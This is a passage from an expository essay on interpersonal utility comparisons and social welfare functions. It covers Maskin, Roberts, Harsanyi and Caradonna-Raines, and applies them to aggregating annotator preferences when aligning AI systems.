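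A weakly utilitarian planner still has some discretion over ties. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response that gives every annotator a utility of 2 and another that gives half of them 3 and the rest 1. The totals are equal, so the planner could break the tie in favor of the more equal distribution.

Eric Maskin, also in 1978, replaced minimal equity with continuity. Only the sum then remains, and equal totals are always equally good.

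Two related results in Blackorby and Bossert's survey help to explain why. Keep Maskin's other conditions, but require only that adding the same constant to everybody's utility leaves the ranking unchanged. The planner must then use either the sum or a rule of the form

−Σ e^(−γuᵢ), with γ > 0.

A larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. Multiplying all utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten, so the ranking can change with the unit of measurement. If instead the planner's ranking only has to stay the same when the unit changes, the possible rules add up powers of people's utilities, such as their square roots. Those rankings can change when everybody's utility rises by the same amount. Under cardinal full comparability, the ranking has to stay the same under both changes, and the sum is the only rule in both families.

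Maskin's result is a weaker argument against priority for the worst-off than it may seem. D'Aspremont and Gevers defend continuity as protection against small measurement errors, which is a good reason to be cautious about leximin when comparisons are rough. But maximin gives the worst-off the same priority and is continuous, so Maskin's result excludes it only through strong Pareto and separability.

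A shorter argument for adding utilities does not assume separability. It uses only anonymity, Pareto and unit comparability, under which the planner may add a different constant to each person's utilities without changing the ranking. D'Aspremont and Gevers give a proof that they credit to the mathematician John Milnor. Suppose the planner compares (1, 5) with (4, 2), which has the same total. By anonymity, (4, 2) is as good as (2, 4). Subtracting 1 from Ann's utilities and 4 from Ben's turns (1, 5) and (2, 4) into (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. So (1, 5) and (4, 2) are equally good. Repeating these steps shows that any two lists with equal totals are equally good, and Pareto then ranks higher totals above lower ones.

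The subtraction discards all information about who is better off. That is reasonable if the planner cannot compare utility levels, but a planner who can compare them needs a separate argument for ignoring them. Blackorby and colleagues therefore separate assumptions about information from ethical conditions such as anonymity and strong Pareto.

### Uses in AI and control engineering

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider an AI system that sets policies such as tax rates and public spending. They call the system aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. Welfare in each state is a power mean of the utilities of N people:

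W = ((1/N) Σ uᵢ^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the average, and as q falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. Berdoz and Wattenhofer cite Roberts for the claim that the best state must maximise some function of people's utilities, so that the AI system's own judgment could at most break ties.

They prove that a policy arbitrarily close to the best one exists if the system can predict the effects of its actions accurately enough. The system estimates welfare by asking a random sample of people for their utilities. The proof does not cover the lowest-utility rule, because a sample can easily miss the worst-off person. A sample of 1,000 people from a million has a 99.9% chance of missing that person.

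Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave the level of comparability open. They list the rules that each level allows, and under full comparability they include only the lowest utility, the highest utility and the sum. Other values of q require a ratio scale. Roberts' formula also allows the median and the average minus a fifth of the gap. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the choice between these levels a philosophical question beyond the scope of their paper, and one common to all systems that use human feedback. They have everybody report utilities between the same two positive bounds, but note that this doesn't make the reports comparable. Their guarantee therefore applies to whatever numbers people report. If Ben's reports use a unit half the size of everyone else's, a system that maximises the average will give his gains double weight and still meet the definition of alignment.

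Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, present the same theory to engineers who automate power grids, transport and other shared services. They match four degrees of comparability to rules, and give Roberts' formula for full comparability. They consider it appropriate only when a designer can justify comparing both utility levels and utility differences.

In one of their examples, a grid operator has to cut some of the solar power that households produce because the grid cannot take it all. Each household's loss is the amount cut multiplied by a number that reflects how much a unit matters to that household. The kind of comparability the operator assumes depends on what it knows. If it knows these numbers, it can minimise the total loss. If it can only tell which household is worse affected, it minimises the largest loss. If the numbers differ and it doesn't know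 them, it maximises the product of the households' gains over a worst case in which they supply nothing.

In another example, Hall and colleagues divide four spare buses between a city and a suburb. They measure each area's benefit by the total waiting time saved, treat these benefits as fully comparable, and maximise the smaller one. They do not argue for the comparison. Minutes are a common physical unit, but a minute's wait may be worse for one passenger than for another. An overlapping group, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), made this point earlier in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*. They use the value of travel time, which depends on people's social and economic circumstances, as an example of something a decision maker may be unable to compare. They warn that designers often assume full comparability "unwittingly", with unintended effects on fairness.

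*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, cites Roberts and Sen for the claim that the level of comparability determines the form of the welfare function. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) gives the formula for full comparability but does not compare households that produce their own power. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) also avoids comparisons and multiplies people's gains. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) offers the average, the geometric mean and the minimum as possible objectives, each of which suits a different assumption about comparability.

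*What is the public's social welfare function?* argues for comparability, but its method requires more than Roberts assumed. Survey respondents state how much social value an extra unit of utility has at seven starting levels, from 3 to 9. Their answers determine how quickly this value falls as utility rises. If it does not fall, the welfare function is the sum of utilities. Otherwise, the function adds up transformed utilities, so the zero on the life satisfaction scale must also be meaningful.

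### Choosing the utilities beforehand

The main objection to this approach is d'Aspremont and Gevers' warning that observers may disagree at the preparation stage, when they choose the comparable utilities.

Their example is the distribution of income. Suppose two observers agree that extra income matters less to people who already have more, and that the planner should maximise the sum of utilities. One takes utility to be the square root of income, and the other the logarithm. In state x, Ann and Ben each earn £25,000. In state y, Ann earns £9,000 and Ben £64,000. With income in thousands, the square roots add up to 10 in x and 11 in y, so the first observer chooses y. The logarithms add up to 6.44 in x and 6.36 in y, so the second chooses x.

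Both observers satisfy every condition in Maskin's theorem. D'Aspremont and Gevers regard their disagreement as one of value judgment, on which "thoroughly rational observers can be in total disagreement", and say that the theory can hardly help to resolve it. This weakens the claim that few reasonable rules remain, because an observer who wants to give the poor more priority can choose utility functions that flatten faster as income rises and still add them up.

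Defenders can reply that an explicit assumption can at least be criticized. Hall and colleagues ask designers to publish the level of comparability they adopt, the resulting rule, and its weights. One of their sample statements justifies equal weights for households because they have identical solar installations and face the same tariff. Anyone who knows the tariffs differ can challenge it. D'Aspremont and Gevers also see an advantage in the preparation stage, because the observer can use measures other than preferences, such as life expectancy or the opportunities open to each person.

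One can also vary the assumption and see whether the decision changes. If a third state gives Ann £16,000 and Ben £49,000, both observers prefer it to x, since the square roots add up to 11 and the logarithms to 6.66. They can agree on that choice without settling which utility function is right. Their disagreement matters only for choices such as the one between x and y, where varying the assumption shows that the decision depends on it but cannot settle which decision is right.

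This kind of check requires separate utility numbers for each person. A developer who fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's pooled choices does not have these, so the developer cannot test what would happen if Ben's unit were twice as large.

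## The view that a planner's ordering supplies the comparisons

A developer who cannot vary the unit of Ben's utility might reply that the trained model already fixes it. The model ranks outcomes on which Ann and Ben disagree, so it trades her gains against his losses at some rate, and that rate could serve as the comparison between them. This reply can work if the planner orders people's situations within social states, but a ranking of whole social states is not enough.

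### Ranking social states

Suppose a planner ranks divisions of income between Ann and Ben by multiplying the two incomes. With incomes in thousands of pounds, (20, 45) is as good as (30, 30), because both products are 900.

One explanation of the planner's ranking is that each person's utility is the logarithm of their income and the planner adds the utilities. Moving from (20, 45) to (30, 30) then raises Ann's utility by about 0.41 and lowers Ben's by the same amount. Another explanation is that each person's utility is their income and the planner multiplies the utilities, in which case Ann gains 10 and Ben loses 15. Both explanations fit every choice the planner makes, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the ranking does not determine whether Ben loses more than Ann gains.

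The second explanation doesn't need a common unit, because doubling all of Ben's utilities doubles every product and doesn't change their order. Even if the planner adds logarithms, the ordering doesn't determine the unit, since Ann's utility could be half the logarithm of her income, with the planner counting it twice. The ordering doesn't determine levels either, because adding 5 to Ben's utility in every state raises every sum by the same amount.

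The ranking contains a rate of exchange between Ann's pounds and Ben's. At (30, 30) the planner would take about £1 from Ben to give Ann £1, and at (20, 45) about £2.25. To turn this into a comparison of utilities, we would need to know how much a pound is worth to each of them.

### Ranking people's situations

A richer ordering covers person-state pairs, so the planner judges, for instance, whether it is better to be Ann in x or Ben in y. Arrow called the source of such judgments "extended sympathy". D'Aspremont and Gevers give a formula for how much information these judgments add. With two people, three states and no ties, there are 36 combinations of individual rankings of the states, but 720 rankings of the six person-state pairs. Each combination therefore leaves 20 ways to place Ann's situations relative to Ben's.

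This ordering supplies level comparability but no units. Suppose the order from worst to best is Ann in x, Ann in y, Ben in y, Ben in x. The numbers 1, 7, 8, 9 fit this order, and so do 1, 2, 3, 9. In a move from x to y, Ann gains 6 and Ben loses 1 on the first numbering, but Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 6 on the second.

Roberts explains that, under the counterparts of Arrow's conditions, a planner with only this information must judge each state by the utility of one person in it, picked out by name or by place in the order of well-being. If the planner treats people alike, it must use the same place in every state, such as the middle or the bottom. If it also satisfies minimal equity, that place must be the bottom, which gives the maximin rule.

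### Ranking gains and losses

The planner can obtain units only by ranking changes, for example by judging that Ann gains more from one move than Ben loses from another. Roberts showed that if a planner using such rankings may look only at changes between the two states at issue, only two people can count, and they must count equally.

His proof starts from an earlier theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers, under which a planner with unit comparability alone must use a weighted sum of utilities. A ranking of changes cannot always determine which option has the larger sum when three or more people have weight, or when two people have unequal weights. Giving weight to only one person would create a dictator, so the planner must give equal weight to exactly two people.

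Other states remove the difficulty by dividing a person's gain into equal parts. Suppose Ben counts twice as much as Ann, and the planner wants to know whether Ann's gain from y to x is more than double Ben's loss. If moving from y to some state m benefits Ann as much as moving from m to x, the planner can compare half of her gain with Ben's loss. With more states, the planner could divide her gain into quarters or eighths, and so measure the ratio of her gain to his loss as finely as desired.

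A complete ranking of changes does not determine the utility numbers when there are too few states. D'Aspremont and Gevers give the example of utilities 1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 5. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3 in the first set and 1, 3 and 4 in the second, so both sets rank the changes the same way. If a policy moves Ann from the middle level to the top, and Ben and Cal from the middle to the bottom, her gain of 2 offsets their combined loss of 2 under the first set, but under the second she gains 3 and the total rises by 1.

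Kaushik Basu showed in 1983 that the ranking does fix the scale if people's utilities fill some interval without gaps. This assumption is reasonable when states differ by small amounts of income. But Roberts' 1980 theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, which also includes profiles with widely spaced utilities like the ones above, so a ranking of changes cannot fix the scale for every profile.

### Combining the two rankings

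A ranking of each person's own gains and losses doesn't show who is better off, but the planner can combine it with a ranking of person-state pairs. Roberts treats these two rankings, when they are compatible, as full comparability. This also depends on having enough states. In the table, a planner uses the two-person rule with k = 1/3, which gives the worse-off person two-thirds of the weight. The second row adds 2 to Ben's utilities.

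| Numbers | Ann in x | Ben in x | Ann in y | Ben in y | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 4⅔ |
| Ben's raised by 2 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 5⅔ | 6 |

In both rows, the order from worst to best is Ben in y, Ann in x, Ben in x, Ann in y, and moving from x to y means Ann gains 8 and Ben loses 6. Yet the planner chooses x on the original numbers and y on the others. D'Aspremont and Gevers therefore list the combination of levels and units as a separate invariance condition, weaker than full comparability.

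One exact tie would be enough to link Ann's utilities to Ben's. If being Ann in some state is just as good as being Ben in some state, their utilities in those states must be equal, so nobody can raise Ben's utilities without raising Ann's.

### Gambles over whom to be

In 1953, the economist John Harsanyi proposed an ordering that directly gives full comparability. The ordering comes from an impartial observer who does not know which member of society they will be and who ranks gambles over person-state pairs. One gamble might be a 70% chance of being Ann in x and a 30% chance of being Ben in x.

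Harsanyi assumed that the observer satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The most important is the independence axiom for gambles, which requires that if p is better than q, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion preserves that ranking. This is a different condition from Arrow's independence. An observer who satisfies the axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function v(x, i). The only other functions whose expected values give the same ranking have the form av(x, i) + b, with the same positive a and the same b for every person i. These are exactly the rewritings that cardinal full comparability permits.

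Suppose the best situation is being Ann in x, with a utility of 100, and the worst is being Ben in x, with a utility of 0. The observer finds being Ann in y as good as a 70% chance of the best situation and a 30% chance of the worst, so its utility is 70. Being Ben in y is as good as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, so its utility is 60. Moving from x to y lowers Ann's utility by 30 and raises Ben's by 60. An observer with an equal chance of being either person has an expected utility of 50 in x and 65 in y, and so prefers y. The method works even with two states because probabilities provide the intermediate points on the utility scale, whereas the ranking of changes required other states to provide them.

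Harsanyi also required the observer to adopt Ann's own preferences among gambles when imagining being her, and likewise for Ben. Ann's choices then determine her part of v up to a scaling factor and a constant, and the observer's choices determine how her scale lines up with Ben's. John Rawls imagined a similar veil of ignorance but argued that people behind it would choose maximin rather than expected utility.

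This ordering implies comparability because the observer made the comparisons when forming it. Someone who considers being Ben in y exactly as good as a 60% chance of being Ann in x has already judged how Ben's life compares with Ann's, and another observer might have said 40%. D'Aspremont and Gevers quote Hammond, who described such numbers as "comparisons of the utilities of different people to the chooser" and contrasted them with comparisons of people's own utilities.

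### What a rule presupposes

We can also reason in the other direction, from a rule to the information it needs. If rewriting the utilities in some way can change the ranking, the rule uses the information that the rewriting destroys. The table applies this test to five rules.

| Rule | Rescale Ben's utilities alone | Add a constant to Ben's alone | Apply one increasing function to everyone's | What the rule needs |
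|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Can change | No change | Can change | Units |
| Maximin | Can change | Can change | No change | Levels |
| k = 1/3 | Can change | Can change | Can change | Both |
| Product of positive utilities | No change | Can change | Can change | A zero point for each person |
| Ann decides | No change | No change | No change | No comparison |

Maximin fails the second test. With utilities of (2, 5) in x and (3, 4) in y, it chooses y. Subtracting 3 from Ben's utilities, the second number in each pair, gives (2, 2) and (3, 1), and maximin then chooses x.

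Failing a test shows that a rule uses a comparison, but not that anyone has made the comparison correctly or at all. A developer who averages annotators' ratings presupposes that the ratings share a unit, even if nobody has considered whether they do.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 looks more promising for a developer, because nobody has to imagine being somebody else. The planner ranks only lotteries, which give each social state some probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017):

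- **Rational individuals.** Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- **Rational planner.** The planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- **Pareto for lotteries.** If everybody finds p at least as good as q, so does the planner. If somebody also strictly prefers p, the planner strictly prefers it.

The first condition gives each person a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, which is one whose expected value ranks lotteries as the person does. It is unique up to a positive scaling and a constant. The theorem says that the planner must rank lotteries by the expected value of

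W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the uᵢ are people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities and the weights are positive.

The reason is easiest to see with two people. Each lottery is a point on a graph, with Ann's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. By Pareto, lotteries at the same point are equally good, so the planner's utility depends only on the point. A coin toss between two lotteries lies halfway between their points, and a planner who follows expected utility also values it halfway between them. The planner's utility must then change at a constant rate along every straight line on the graph, so it is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways.

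These conditions exclude any concern for inequality in utility. For example, if three outcomes give Ann and Ben utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a planner with k = 1/3 scores them at 3⅓, 3⅓ and 4, and prefers the equal one. A coin toss between the first two gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 5 each, so both prefer the toss to (4, 4). But a planner who follows expected utility values the toss at only 3⅓, and chooses (4, 4) instead. Harsanyi's answer is that the planner should stop caring about inequality in utility. Among the rules that fit Roberts' formula, only weighted averages satisfy the conditions.

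The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the planner should be free to depart from expected utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a later version of his example with two identical twins and a coin. The first policy gives one unit of utility to the first twin for certain. The second gives one unit to whichever twin wins the toss. The third gives one unit to each twin on tails and nothing to either on heads. Each policy has an expected total of 1, so Harsanyi's planner with equal weights is indifferent. Many people think the second policy is better than the first because it gives both twins a chance, and that the third is better still because the twins end up equal. One way to get this ranking is to average an evaluation of the twins' prospects before the toss with an evaluation of the results after it.

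### What the aggregation theorem fixes

Without assuming any invariance condition, the theorem restricts how the planner uses units and levels, which the ranking of incomes could not do. Suppose the planner finds utilities of (8, 14) and (10, 10) equally good, as the rule with k = 1/3 implies. Mixing each with an equal chance of (20, 0) gives expected utilities of (14, 7) and (15, 5). By the independence axiom for gambles, these must also be equally good, but their scores under the rule are 9⅓ and 8⅓.

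The mixing halved all the utilities and added 10 to Ann's alone. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the same argument works for any common scaling factor and any separate constant for each person. The planner's ranking therefore does not depend on utility levels and passes the test for unit comparability, although nobody assumed either property. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, use this argument to connect Harsanyi's result to Sen's framework.

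But the theorem fixes the weights and the units only jointly. Suppose Ann's utility u and Ben's utility v both run from 0 to 1, and the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of 2u + v. If u′ = 2u, then u′ represents Ann's preferences among lotteries equally well, and the planner's formula becomes u′ + v. The planner's choices therefore fit both a description in which Ann counts twice as much as Ben and one in which they count equally but Ann has twice as much at stake.

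The rate of exchange between Ann and Ben is therefore definite, but it may reflect a fact about their welfare, a decision to favour Ann, or both. As Hall and colleagues put it, interpersonal comparisons enter Harsanyi's theorem through the weights. The theorem also doesn't determine who is better off, since adding 5 to v in every state leaves the ranking unchanged.

D'Aspremont and Mongin show that an anonymity condition makes the weights equal, but it does so only after somebody has chosen the utility functions it applies to. Applying anonymity to u and v gives u + v, while applying it to u′ and v gives 2u + v. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise concludes that a version of the theorem for large populations cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function already has a cardinal meaning. D'Aspremont and Gevers add that the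 utilities of even two people with identical preferences among lotteries can enter the sum on different scales, and that the social ranking may depend heavily on which scales the observer picked.

Recent work makes this choice explicit. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by assuming that extreme alternatives are comparable across people. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* shows that several well-known methods for aggregating expected-utility preferences, including Harsanyi's, amount to adding comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they implicitly use.

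Both of Harsanyi's theorems are also limited to a single profile, meaning one set of people with given preferences, as John Weymark points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). If Ben's preferences changed, the conditions would still require a weighted sum, but the weights could be completely different. A planner who wants the same weights for every profile needs a further condition that links the profiles, much as independence does in Roberts' theorem.

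### Use in AI alignment

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as the usual technical argument for aligning AI systems with people's aggregate preferences. The argument treats the AI system as the planner. If the system and all the people it serves satisfy expected utility theory, and the system respects unanimous preferences, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. A veil-of-ignorance argument is supposed to justify equal weights.

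*The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies this to learning from human feedback, using Harsanyi's theorem to justify a reward model that estimates average utility across a varied population of users. It acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem is about lotteries. The theorem's weighted sum follows from how people and the planner evaluate lotteries. Without them, a planner could rank outcomes by the product of people's utilities without violating any of the theorem's conditions, as in the example of the two incomes.

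A developer could in principle collect the missing information by asking annotators, for instance, whether they prefer response B for certain or an equal chance of A and C. Such questions are fairly realistic, since a language model samples its responses at random. The answers would fix each annotator's utilities up to a unit and a zero point, but the developer would still have to choose the units.

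*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also takes the sum of utilities as an objective, and looks for training methods that maximise it while limiting the harm to any person or group. It applies these methods to real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, responses from language models and trolley problems. The methods assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as a patient's age. Doubling all of Ben's feature weights does not change his preferences, but it doubles his influence on the total.

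Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires everybody to have the same beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben bet on a football match, and the winner gains one unit of utility while the loser loses two. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects to gain 0.7 and wants the bet. But their total utility falls by one whoever wins, so a planner who adds up their utilities must refuse a bet that both prefer. The same conflict would arise if people disagreed about an AI system's answers partly because they had different beliefs about the facts. Greaves cites a reply by Mongin and d'Aspremont, who argue that a planner should defer to people's tastes but need not defer to their factual beliefs.

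Another question is which preferences to add. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theorem best fits preferences about one's own welfare, but annotators usually judge something else, such as whether a response is helpful or harmful. Even when developers ask about personal preferences, the answers may leave out much that people care about. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, though they might object to it on legal or moral grounds.

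### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Even with agreed weights, the theorem adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure how well off people are. Sen raised this objection in the 1970s and Weymark later made it precise. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls it "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism.

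Suppose Ann's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of her welfare. She is then indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, even though the gamble's expected welfare is 50. Her preferences are rational by the standards of expected utility theory. If Ben is like her, Harsanyi's planner adds up the square roots of their welfare. If option x gives one of them a welfare of 0 and the other 100, and option y gives each of them 36, the sums are 10 for x and 12 for y, so the planner chooses y. A utilitarian who adds up welfare itself chooses x, by 100 to 72. This planner is a prioritarian, someone who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off.

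Harsanyi did not accept any welfare scale apart from the one that gambles reveal. In a passage quoted by Greaves, he accused Sen of proposing an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which a planner acts like a utilitarian but declines to use the word. Sen thought people can judge by introspection how large a gain in welfare is, whatever they would choose under risk. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), Sen concluded that the impartial observer argument was "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense", and that the aggregation theorem was "primarily a representation theorem".

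Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning what "welfare" meant. The early utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but in her view their words did not settle how much better, so several scales fitted what they said equally well. Harsanyi picked one of those scales and showed that utilitarianism was true on it, so he had not confused utility with some other quantity. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Her argument depends on ordinary comparisons of gains being that indefinite. Someone who is confident, before considering any gamble, that relief from severe pain is a far greater benefit than a slightly better lunch has some idea of the size of gains that doesn't depend on gambles, though perhaps not enough to single out one scale.

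Fleurbaey and Mongin instead suppose that a utilitarian ranking already orders certain outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. They prove that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted version of that sum. This strengthens the link with utilitarianism, but only for someone who grants that the original sum makes sense. Broome and Mathias Risse also defend Harsanyi's conclusion, using the theory of measurement. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agrees that their argument identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but does not find it a compelling defence.

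Franz Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2022, revised 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for separating welfare from von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Dietrich treats this utility as a mixture of a person's welfare and their attitude to risk in welfare. Someone may refuse a fair bet because each extra pound adds less to their welfare than the one before, or because they dislike risking their welfare, even if every pound adds the same amount. Their choices among gambles can be identical in both cases.

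Dietrich proves that welfare equals von Neumann-Morgenstern utility only if people are neutral towards risk in welfare. He replaces neutrality with the weaker assumption that their attitude to risk is constant. For example, if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4 for certain. A planner who adds up the utilities of two people with this attitude finds welfare levels of 1 and 2 as good as 1.4 each, although total welfare is 3 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi's theorem, read in terms of welfare, supports prioritarianism. He prefers a form of utilitarianism in which society adopts people's average attitude to risk.

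His assumption may be wrong, since people might well become less cautious as their welfare rises. It also requires us to know each person's attitude to risk, because choices alone no longer fix welfare up to a unit and a zero point.

Greaves and Dietrich disagree about the scale for one person, but neither gives a way to compare Ann with Ben. Greaves explicitly accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and sets the matter aside. Dietrich's assumption makes the weights even harder to interpret. A constant aversion to risk in welfare gives utility the form −e^(−ρw), where w is welfare and ρ is about 0.82 in his example. Doubling Ann's weight then has the same effect as lowering her welfare by about 0.84 in every state. A planner who ranks lotteries by 2u + v might be favouring Ann, or might believe that she is worse off than Ben.

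## The view that a common unit can be constructed from preferences

In Harsanyi's theorem, weights cannbe separated from units because nothing outside Ann's and Ben's preferences connects her scale with his. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described what was missing as an "outside thing" that both people could measure. Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines try to supply one in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, using only people's rankings of outcomes. Their theory supports adding utilities, but it compares only gains and losses, and the same preferences are often consistent with several units.

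### A good that everyone values in the same way

Suppose a town is choosing p, the hectares of park, and h, the hours a day that the library opens. Ann's utility is p + 2√h. Ben lives next to the library and dislikes the noise, so his utility is p − h/5. An extra hectare raises both utilities by 1, regardless of the park's size or the library's hours, so hectares can serve as a common unit. Extending the hours from 4 to 9 raises Ann's utility by 2 and lowers Ben's by 1, so she gains the equivalent of two hectares and he loses the equivalent of one.

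Caradonna and Raines generalise from hectares to any rule φ that "adds" t units of something to a state x and so produces another state, φₜ(x). Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding t units and then t′ more must give the same result as adding t + t′ at once. The rule is a common unit if, for every person i and every feasible t,

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t.

On this view, a utility profile is called comparable when a common unit exists. The rule itself does not refer to anyone's preferences.

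A common unit need not be a physical good. In one example, which uses lotteries over good and bad prizes, the rule shifts probability from the bad prizes to the good ones and leaves the relative chances within each group unchanged. This rule works for anyone whose utility is the log-odds of getting a good prize plus any function of those relative chances.

Every smooth utility function without flat spots has at least one unit, and the unit determines the function up to an added constant. Choosing a unit for Ann therefore sets her scale. If Cal ranks everything as Ann does but has twice her utility, whatever adds 1 to Ann's utility adds 2 to Cal's, so they have no common unit. The definition therefore cannot express the idea that Cal cares twice as much as Ann about everything. Caradonna and Raines ask when a planner can consistently treat utilities as amounts of the same thing. They do not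 claim to measure what people feel, and the planner can be consistent even if the amounts are incorrect.

### A test for a common unit

The test uses each person's gradient, which lists how fast their utility changes with each dimension of the outcome. When the library opens for 4 hours, Ann's gradient is (1, 0.5) and Ben's is (1, −0.2).

A common unit provides, at each state, a direction of change in which everybody's utility rises at a rate of 1. In the town, that direction is toward more park. Any weighted sum of the utilities whose weights add up to 1, even if some are negative, also rises at a rate of 1 in that direction, so the same weighted sum of their gradients cannot be zero. The set of all such sums of gradients is their affine hull. Caradonna and Raines prove that a profile is comparable exactly when this hull does not contain zero at any state, provided that the number of independent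 gradients is the same everywhere. To prove that a common unit exists when the hull does not contain zero, they show that each state has a suitable direction and join these directions smoothly into one rule.

Two people with directly opposed tastes have no common unit. If Ann's utility is p and Ben's is −p, their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and half of each adds up to zero. Rescaling doesn't help, because if Ben's utility is −3p, weights of ¾ on Ann and ¼ on Ben also give zero. No change benefits both of them, so nothing can serve as the unit. An annotator who wants longer answers and one who wants shorter answers are in this position if answers differ only in length. If answers also differ in accuracy and both annotators value it, a common unit exists. The theory therefore provides no comparison in cases of pure conflict, where a planner most needs one.

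When the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the test excludes nothing. Doubling Ben's utility in the town changes his gradient to (2, −0.4). The direction (1, 0) no longer works, but a mixture of more park and longer hours, (0.64, 0.71), raises both utilities at a rate of about 1. The original profile and the doubled one both pass, so the test cannot show which is right. The gradients of a few annotators judging answers that vary in many ways could easily be linearly independent.

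With three people and two dimensions, preferences usually fail the test. Suppose Ann's utility is √(ph), Ben cares only about the library and has utility h, and Cal cares only about the park and has utility p. With 4 hectares of park and 1 library hour, their gradients are (¼, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Weighted by −4, 4 and 1, which add up to 1, the gradients sum to zero. Preferences pass only if, at every state, the three gradients lie on a straight line that does not go through zero.

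A change of scale sometimes achieves this. Replacing everyone's utility with its logarithm changes the gradients at the same state to (⅛, ½), (0, 1) and (¼, 0). Ann's is now halfway between Ben's and Cal's, at this state and every other. The common unit is an equal percentage increase in park and library hours.

These three people have unusually convenient preferences. A new scale for Ann must still give equal numbers to states she finds equally good, and in most cases this leaves too little freedom to line up the gradients everywhere. Caradonna and Raines show how restrictive this is with an example of four people and three dimensions. Three of the people care about one dimension each, and the fourth has utility f(x₁ + x₂) + x₃, where f rises ever more slowly. Near any given state, a common unit exists only if f belongs to a single family of curves that includes logarithms, powers and exponentials.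 So a developer with thousands of varied annotators cannot expect a common unit to exist.

### Why the planner must add

Suppose a planner ranks states only for comparable profiles, satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and uses only unit comparisons. Caradonna and Raines prove that if the social ranking is also smooth, the planner must rank states by the sum of utilities.

Earlier results reached the same conclusion for an unrestricted domain. The new theorem shows that it still holds when the planner excludes most profiles. The proof works because it uses only a few states at a time, and for any finite list of states and any utility numbers on them, some comparable profile has exactly those numbers.

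That fact also limits the test's usefulness to a developer. Numerical ratings of a finite number of responses always pass it, even if the developer multiplies Ben's ratings by ten. The test is useful only to someone who knows how utilities vary over a continuous range of outcomes.

The theorem concerns units of utility, not levels. In the town with the noisy library, adding 100 to Ann's utility in every state does not change how much she values a hectare, so we cannot tell from a common unit whether she is better off than Ben. A common unit therefore provides less than the cardinal full comparability that Roberts assumed, and too little information for a planner to apply maximin or the rule with k = 1/3.

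### Several units for the same preferences

Ann, Ben and Cal's preferences over the park and library hours are compatible with more than one common unit. A planner could define a unit as an increase in both by the same percentage, or as an increase in which library hours grow at half the rate of the park. To switch from the first unit to the second while keeping Cal's utility scale fixed, the planner must double Ben's scale and multiply Ann's by 4/3, so that each unit still adds the same amount to everyone's utility.

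| | Park and hours grow at the same rate | Hours grow at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | ½ ln p + ½ ln h | ⅔ ln p + ⅔ ln h |
| Ben's utility | ln h | 2 ln h |
| Cal's utility | ln p | ln p |
| Total with 4 hectares and 1 hour | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| Total with 1 hectare and 3 hours | 1.65 | 2.93 |

Both profiles pass the test and represent the same preferences, but the planner chooses the larger park under the first unit and the longer hours under the second. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical considerations.

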